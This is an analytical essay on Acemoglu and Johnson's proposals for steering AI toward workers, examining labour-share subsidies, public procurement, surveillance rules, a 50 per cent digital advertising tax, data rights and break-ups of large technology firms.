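Equal taxes would remove a bias against workers without favoring any particular technology. Subsidies require governments to choose which technologies to support, and Acemoglu and Johnson rely on the example of renewable energy. *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* (Acemoglu, 2023) describes how it worked. Governments first developed a way to measure the carbon that different activities emit. Some then taxed or limited emissions, and they paid for research into solar, wind and geothermal power. Households became willing to pay more for clean energy, and voters and employees put pressure on governments and companies.

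Redirecting technology depends on measuring its effects, which Acemoglu admits is harder for automation than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whatever emits it, but the same teaching software can assist teachers in one school and replace them in another. He suggests that the government use labour's share of value added as the measure and support technologies that tend to raise it.

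This is a partial and unconvincing answer to Smith's doubt that anyone can classify a technology in advance. Officials can observe the labour share only after firms have adopted a technology, but Acemoglu himself says that the guidelines must exist before the research starts. The share also moves for reasons unrelated to technology. If a firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 outsources cleaners who earn 10, its value added falls to 90 and its wage bill to 50. Its labour share drops from 60 to about 56 per cent even though its technology has not changed.

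*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects more broadly that officials cannot predict what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines, which many people expected to wipe out bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. AEI also repeats Gans's question about which market failure the government would be correcting.

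Acemoglu and Johnson had already conceded part of this objection in the book by asking governments only to set incentives. At the launch of the 2026 paper, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly", and Acemoglu said that government could not do it alone. But governments have to know what to reward even if they only set incentives, so the objection still applies to a general subsidy for "pro-worker" AI. AEI's promise that higher wages will eventually follow higher productivity is less convincing, because the handloom weavers waited a long time for higher wages.

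The objection matters less where the government is already the customer. A public school's decision about software affects its teachers even if it buys none. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore concentrate on health care and education. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools and 39 per cent of spending on higher education. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, could for example pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would give companies a reason to build those tools.

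Public money has changed the technology used in hospitals and schools before. About 10 per cent of American hospitals had electronic health records when Congress introduced payments and penalties in 2009, and nearly all did within a decade. Federal subsidies for internet connections helped bring Wi-Fi to 95 per cent of public school classrooms by 2021. Both cases show that the government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can pick the version that is best for staff. Doctors, for example, have long complained about the typing that electronic records require.

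Acemoglu and colleagues propose in the memo that independent experts in a central AI unit advise which tools are good enough for schools and hospitals, but they acknowledge that such experts are hard to recruit when technology companies pay much more. They repeated the five policies for Europe in a VoxEU column, with the unit at EU level. Under the 2026 list, which omits the certification scheme, officials would set goals for AI in schools and hospitals and buy tools that meet them. This is more realistic because a hospital can check whether a tool helps its nurses diagnose patients without deciding whether the tool is pro-worker in general.

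The federal government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which the 2026 paper calls "surely enough money to move the needle". That is doubtful for AI as a whole. A few large technology companies were already spending $20–30 billion a year, according to a 2017 estimate that Acemoglu cites in his lecture. Industry also hired close to 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. But $3 billion could pay for a lot of research on how people and AI make decisions together, which is a gap worth filling because some combinations of the two do better than either alone and others do worse.

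Acemoglu and colleagues would award some of the money through competitions, on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. This would avoid committing to one design, though they doubt that many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in America. The memo's examples of DARPA's success are self-driving cars and dexterous robots. Both are automation technologies, so they are evidence that prizes can speed up a technology, but not that prizes can make it pro-worker.

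### Surveillance and worker voice

AI has made it cheap to watch people at work, and employers can now choose from hundreds of monitoring systems. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one used by Teleperformance, a call-centre company that put cameras in the homes of staff in Colombia. The software marks workers as idle if they do not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time. If it detects someone eating at the desk or looking at a phone, it sends managers a screenshot.

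The paper's evidence that monitoring harms workers is thin. It consists of a survey of workers' self-reported mental health and undercover reporting on warehouse workers who skipped toilet breaks to keep their jobs. Employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already unpleasant, so the survey cannot show how much of the distress comes from the monitoring.

The economic argument for regulating surveillance is better. Suppose slacking is worth $1,000 a year to a worker, and her manager catches one slacker in ten. Losing the job has to cost her at least $10,000 to deter her, so the firm pays her about that much more than she could earn elsewhere. If cameras catch one slacker in two, $2,000 is enough. The other $8,000 goes from the worker to the firm, and she produces no more than before. Cheaper labour may lead the firm to hire more people, so some other workers could gain. But surveillance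 is a clearer target for regulation than automation, because much of the firm's profit from it can come from lower pay instead of higher output.

In the memo, Acemoglu and colleagues call for federal safety rules to restrict poorly tested AI in monitoring, hiring and dismissal. Acemoglu suggested to the Senate that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration could regulate surveillance. This approach would suit injuries and stress but do little about the $8,000 pay cut, because lower pay is not a safety hazard.

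California has tried a narrower rule. Since 2022 large warehouses have had to tell workers their quotas in writing, and the quotas must leave time for meals, rest and using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written quotas. Amazon appealed and said it did not use fixed quotas. The fine shows that a state can enforce such a rule against a large employer, but not that the work became easier. The law also avoids having to classify technologies, because it regulates what employers demand rather than the software they use.

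Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI by bargaining. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. They also agreed that AI output would not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio cannot use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Smith could not find a case in the book of a union changing how employers use a technology, and this agreement is the nearest to one. But it covers only the studios' use of AI, so it doesn't limit what AI companies build. Screenwriters are also unusually well organised, whereas only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

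Jacobin calls Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague", and the criticism is fairest on worker organisation. The book makes stronger worker organisation a condition for everything else. The 2026 paper says that "institutional mechanisms for worker input could prove valuable" and that unions can help, but it does not specify the mechanisms or explain how to make it easier to join a union. Acemoglu's remark that redirecting AI must be a "collective effort" doesn't supply these details either. The programme is oddly much more precise about tax than about power, the subject of the book.

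### Who owns a worker's skill

Companies train AI on their own employees' work, as well as on books, journalism and art. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to asking a worker to train an apprentice who will replace her. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is a mild example, because the best agents helped train it but gained little from it. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers ownership of their capabilities and creative output, so that they still have a reason to develop new skills.

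They do not say how. An employer usually owns what its staff produce, and one call-centre agent's conversations are a tiny part of what a model learns from. Each agent would probably earn very little from payment for her own contribution, so a collective agreement looks more practical than an individual right. The screenwriters' contract left open whether studios may train AI on existing scripts, even though writers had much more bargaining power than call-centre staff.

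The licensing proposal would help workers trying to enter a trade but often hurt those already in it. If AI lets a nurse practitioner handle diagnoses that once needed a doctor, rules that reserve the work for doctors waste the tool. The American Medical Association has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades. Research on licensing generally finds that it raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. Patients and nurses would probably gain from looser rules, but doctors could lose some of their pay premium, so under the same paper's five-part scheme the reform is expertise-levelling and its effect on workers is ambiguous. Letting more people sell a skill also conflicts with the proposal to protect expertise by making skills harder to copy. Both reforms may be good ideas, but calling them "pro-worker" doesn't explain why.

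### Training and basic income

The book proposes public support for training, and the tax study adds a reason for it. High taxes on labour reduce the reward for learning a skill, so people learn too little. When Acemoglu and colleagues included this effect in their model, the best tax rate on labour fell further.

Trials of retraining have had mixed results. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train low-wage workers for good jobs in particular industries. The programmes raised earnings by about an eighth to a third. But they screen applicants and give trainees a lot of support, so the results may not carry over to a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has just lost her job. In 2017, the research firm Mathematica reported on a large federal trial of the general programme for adults and displaced workers, and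 found that access to training money had not raised earnings after 30 months. Training seems to work when it leads to a specific job that employers want to fill. AI makes such jobs harder to identify, because it may automate them before trainees benefit from the course.

Acemoglu and Johnson reject a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the main answer. They think it costs more than ordinary benefits and does less for people in need. A payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, although higher taxes on the better-off could recover much of it. They also think people need to feel they contribute to society, and that a payment cannot provide this feeling. They call the idea defeatist because it accepts a future with little work that better technology could prevent.

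The argument about cost is sound as long as most people have jobs. The argument about meaning is weaker, because losing your job while your neighbours keep theirs is different from everyone working less. The book does not consider shorter working hours as a way to share the gains from automation. The charge of defeatism assumes that redirecting technology will work. In the 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write that it is "foolish to treat the AGI future as certain" and that society should prepare for many possible futures. In some of those futures, AI does most of the work whatever the government subsidises, and people need another source of income. A stronger safety net would help in all of them, and governments can build one without predicting what a technology will do. Even AEI supports better safety nets and more training, yet neither is among the nine directions.

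## Remedies for platforms: advertising tax, data rights and break-ups

The rest of Acemoglu and Johnson's programme targets technology companies. They want to tax digital advertising, give people rights over their data and break up the largest firms. They emphasise the tax most, because they think advertising determines what many of these companies build.

### Does advertising cause the harm?

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, argue that platforms that sell advertisements earn more the longer people stay and the more the platforms know about them. Their engineers therefore build algorithms that hold attention, and hate speech, sensational news and posts that provoke envy or outrage hold it well. This harms users' mental health and spreads political extremism. Subscription services struggle against free rivals, and investment goes into tracking and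 persuading people instead of into tools that inform them or make them more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson expect generative AI to worsen these problems by making individually targeted advertising more profitable.

The examples in "Power and Progress" show harm on social media more clearly than they show that advertising caused it. In Myanmar, Facebook became the main medium for organising violence against the Rohingya minority, but government-controlled media were spreading the same hatred. In India, many of the rumours that preceded the lynchings of 2018 spread on WhatsApp, which then had no advertisements or algorithm choosing what people saw. Acemoglu and Johnson also say that the new algorithms YouTube developed with Google's AI researchers from 2015 opened more paths to radicalisation. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later found that most people who watched extremist channels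 in 2020 already subscribed to them or followed links from elsewhere. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the earlier algorithm may have been worse.

Experiments give better evidence of what social media does to its users. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers then paid $102 to a random group of those who had asked for less than that. People who deactivated their accounts gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, and their political views became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news.

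The result on polarisation was not replicated in a larger experiment that many of the same researchers ran before the 2020 election, which found effects close to zero among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In both experiments almost everyone else stayed on the platform, so neither can show what would happen to politics if the platform changed for everybody.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues came closer to that question in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), which Acemoglu and Johnson cite. They asked roughly 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. If other students kept their accounts, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average user would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. After accounting for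 the harm of being left out, the researchers estimated that 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if the product did not exist. They call this a "product market trap", in which people stay mainly because others do.

College students are not typical users, and these students were putting a price on a mass exit that none of them had experienced. A bigger problem for the tax is that the trap comes from the fear of missing out, so a TikTok that cost $5 a month might trap students just as well. None of these experiments compared a platform that sells advertisements with one that sells subscriptions, and the case for the tax depends on that comparison.

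### A 50 per cent tax

Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat tax of 50 per cent on American digital advertising revenue once a company earns more than $500 million a year from it. They would tax revenue rather than profits because companies can move profits to tax havens, and they would not tax subscription income. Their wording could mean that the tax applies to all of a company's advertising revenue or only to the part above $500 million. A company with $10 billion of advertising revenue would owe $5 billion under the first reading and $4.75 billion under the second. Under the first, however, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $250 million.

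An earlier plan by the economist Paul Romer would charge the $10 billion firm only $250 million. The Statesman's *Taxing gatekeepers~II* gives his rates, which start at 5 per cent on revenue between $5 billion and $10 billion and climb to 72.5 per cent above $60 billion. Romer wants large firms to split up, and two firms with $5 billion in revenue each would pay nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson want smaller firms to give up advertising as well.

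Suppose a platform earns $100 a year per user from advertising and could earn $60 from subscriptions. A 50 per cent tax on advertising revenue leaves it with $50, so it switches to subscriptions. At any rate below 40 per cent, advertising still pays better.

Even a 50 per cent tax may be too low to move Facebook from advertising to subscriptions. Meta, its owner, reported revenue of about $227 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada in 2023, nearly all of it from advertising. After the tax, that would be about $113. A subscription of $10 a month would bring in as much only if about 95 per cent of current users paid. If a fifth of them paid, the price would have to be about $47 a month. Facebook would probably keep its advertisements and pay the tax. It would have no new reason to calm its feed, because an extra advertisement costs almost nothing to show and the tax wouldn't change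 which feed earns the most. Subscription start-ups could still gain, since their free rivals would have less money to spend on attracting users.

Platforms may also try to pass the tax on. When Austria introduced a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising in 2020, Google added a 5 per cent fee to advertisers' bills. But Google sells most of its advertisements by auction, and an advertiser who faces a fee can bid less, so we cannot tell from the fee who bears the tax.

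The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank critical of such taxes, estimated that the lower price of digital advertising saves businesses and consumers in Maryland $1.2–2.0 billion a year. Acemoglu and Johnson see much advertising as an arms race between rivals, so cheaper advertisements partly mean more waste. Both views are probably right about some advertisers. Cheaper advertisements help a new plumber find customers, but two large shoe brands may be using them to compete for the same people.

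The tax would also fall on advertising that doesn't depend on making users angry. A search engine can show plumbers' advertisements to someone looking for a plumber without angering her first. Yet Google's parent Alphabet, which earns most of its advertising revenue from search, would pay more than any other company. Acemoglu and Johnson also want to discourage news outlets such as the New York Times from manipulating readers, but the Times would have paid nothing in 2023 because it earned only about $318 million from digital advertising.

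AI companies are also an awkward case for an advertising tax, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew by selling subscriptions and business services. Acemoglu and Johnson still class ChatGPT as automation, so a company can evidently pursue machine intelligence without selling advertisements. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and a tax might keep chatbots from adopting social media's business model. This may be the tax's best use, because a business model is easier to discourage before a company depends on it.

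### What Maryland's tax can show

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. It taxes a company's revenue from digital advertising in the state at 2.5 to 10 per cent, with higher rates for companies with more worldwide revenue. It applies only to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. Legislators hoped it would raise up to $250 million a year for schools, but receipts have fallen well short.

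The tax has been in litigation for most of its existence. A county judge struck it down in October 2022, partly because it singles out online advertising, which the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states to do. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023, saying the companies should have gone to the state's tax court first, and companies then took their refund claims there. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland had violated free speech by banning companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on advertisers' bills. The state kept collecting the tax during the litigation.

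Congress could impose an advertising tax more easily than states could, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts states and Congress can amend it. But in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a 2 per cent Louisiana tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. A federal tax with the declared purpose of changing how media companies win attention would invite a similar challenge on free speech grounds.

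Acemoglu and Johnson expected other democracies to follow willingly because most of the tax would fall on American companies, but that has turned out to be an obstacle. Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

None of this tests whether a high tax would change what platforms build. In the example above, a 10 per cent tax leaves the platform with $90 from advertising against $60 from subscriptions, so it keeps its advertisements. Maryland also has less than 2 per cent of the American population, too few people for Facebook to redesign its feed. Acemoglu and Johnson would predict that Maryland's tax changes nothing about the product. Maryland's experience is still useful evidence on collection, lawsuits and who pays. ITEP's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* puts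 the big technology companies' American advertising sales at about $250 billion in 2025. A 50 per cent federal tax, far larger than any government has tried, could therefore raise up to $125 billion a year if nobody changed their behaviour.

### When one person's data reveals another's

The book also supports giving people ownership of their data, so that companies have to pay for it. But Acemoglu's own theoretical work shows why individual ownership would do little. *Too Much Data* (2022), written with Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, models a platform that buys data from people who resemble one another, so each person's data helps the platform predict the others.

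Suppose a platform wants to buy data from two colleagues, Ann and Ben. Each person's data reveals everything about that person and 80 per cent as much about the other. If the platform knew everything about them, each would lose $10 worth of privacy and the platform would gain $6 per person. The loss is bigger than the gain, so it would be better if neither sold their data.

But if Ben expects Ann to sell, he expects to lose $8 of privacy without being paid, even if he keeps his own data. Selling it would raise his loss by only $2. Ann reasons the same way about Ben. The platform can therefore buy both sets of data for about $2 each, paying $4 for information worth $12 to it, while Ann and Ben each give up $10 of privacy. Both end up worse off, even though they own their data and sell it voluntarily.

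If they bargained together instead, they would want at least $20 and the platform would offer at most $12, so there would be no sale. If the information were worth $15 per person, they could sell it for between $20 and $30. This is why the model points towards collective bargaining over data, and the book also discusses data unions.

A data union would need almost everyone to join, though. If Ann and Ben refuse to sell their data but a third colleague with similar habits agrees, the platform still learns most of what it wanted. A screenwriters' union can strike because studios need writers, but a platform can predict a great deal about people who refuse from the data of those who agree. *Too Much Data* suggests instead that an intermediary remove what the data reveals about other people before the platform gets it. Rules on what platforms may collect would also avoid the need for almost everyone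 to join a union.

The conclusion also depends on the numbers. If Ann and Ben lost only $3 of privacy each, sharing would be worthwhile overall and the dispute would be about how to divide the money. In *Harms of AI* (2023), Acemoglu argues more broadly that the present use of data does harm, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much people really lose.

In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu proposed a different kind of data market, in which experts can create and trade high-quality data, according to the introduction to Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026). The introduction lists these markets alongside the familiar taxes and subsidies. The essay appeared in the first issue of a quarterly that Microsoft AI funds, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker'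 systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's call to "invest in the infrastructure for pro-worker AI".

Expert data is a more promising thing to sell than browsing history. A tool that helps electricians find faults needs examples of how good electricians do it, and few of them write this down for free. But companies such as Mercor and Scale AI already pay doctors, lawyers and programmers for training examples, so the market exists without a new policy. This market also has the same weakness as Ann and Ben's. If a hundred electricians can supply much the same examples, the hundredth can charge very little, and those who refuse to sell are still affected by a model trained on the others' examples. Selling the examples also doesn't determine how they are used, since a developer can build either an assistant or a replacement from them. Acemoglu's market would need collective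 agreements on both price and use to be reliably good for electricians.

### Breaking up the largest firms

Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that the largest AI companies combine concentrated ownership with influence over their regulators. He and Johnson want to break up big technology firms for two reasons. The first is that dominant firms can use their market power against customers and rivals. The second, which is more important for redirecting AI, is that these firms can narrow the range of technologies being developed, for example by buying a start-up whose ideas do not suit them.

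Acemoglu's 2026 essay gives the example of Dragon, a speech-recognition program he has used since 1997, when an injury stopped him typing. It was already nearly 95 per cent accurate, but a series of takeovers followed, the last by Microsoft in 2022, and he thinks speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better than in 2000. This is weak evidence against big companies, because the first buyer was a Belgian firm that soon went bankrupt amid fraud, and Google, Apple and OpenAI have greatly improved speech recognition elsewhere.

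Acemoglu and Johnson do not think break-ups are enough, because Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would go on doing the same harm as separate companies with the same business model. Romer, on the podcast behind Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising* (2021), also doubted that antitrust law would be enough, and warned that these firms can capture the government that is supposed to control them.

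American courts have been reluctant to order break-ups. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, citing competition from AI chatbots as one reason. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Both sides appealed. In a separate case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies. The Justice Department asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange, but at closing arguments that November she worried about how long a sale would take.

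The government lost its case against Meta in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly in social networking because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it. The Federal Trade Commission appealed. The ruling contains good evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's doubts about competition. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. Meta had responded to competition from TikTok by filling its feeds with strangers' videos chosen by an algorithm, which made its products more like the ones Acemoglu and Johnson complain about.

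These cases deal with market power because that is what antitrust law covers. A court can decide whether Google illegally shut out rivals, but no law covers whether it narrowed the range of invention. Mehta's data-sharing order may do more for diversity than a sale of Chrome would have, because a new search company would benefit more from data than from Google losing its browser. But the order also gives more companies access to people's searches, so it has to protect privacy.

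Even a successful break-up might not change the direction of AI. Small firms can pursue automation as much as large ones do, and Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, openly aims to automate all work. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that with more firms, there are more chances for one to try something else. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a serious pro-worker product, the chance of at least one such product would be 14 per cent with three developers and 64 per cent with twenty.

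However, the chances are not independent, because developers sell to the same customers and raise money from the same investors. As Acemoglu's essay describes, technology companies build automation tools because they think businesses want them, and businesses plan around automation because they expect to be offered nothing else. Splitting a company in two does not change what its customers plan to buy, but public purchasing for hospitals and schools could.
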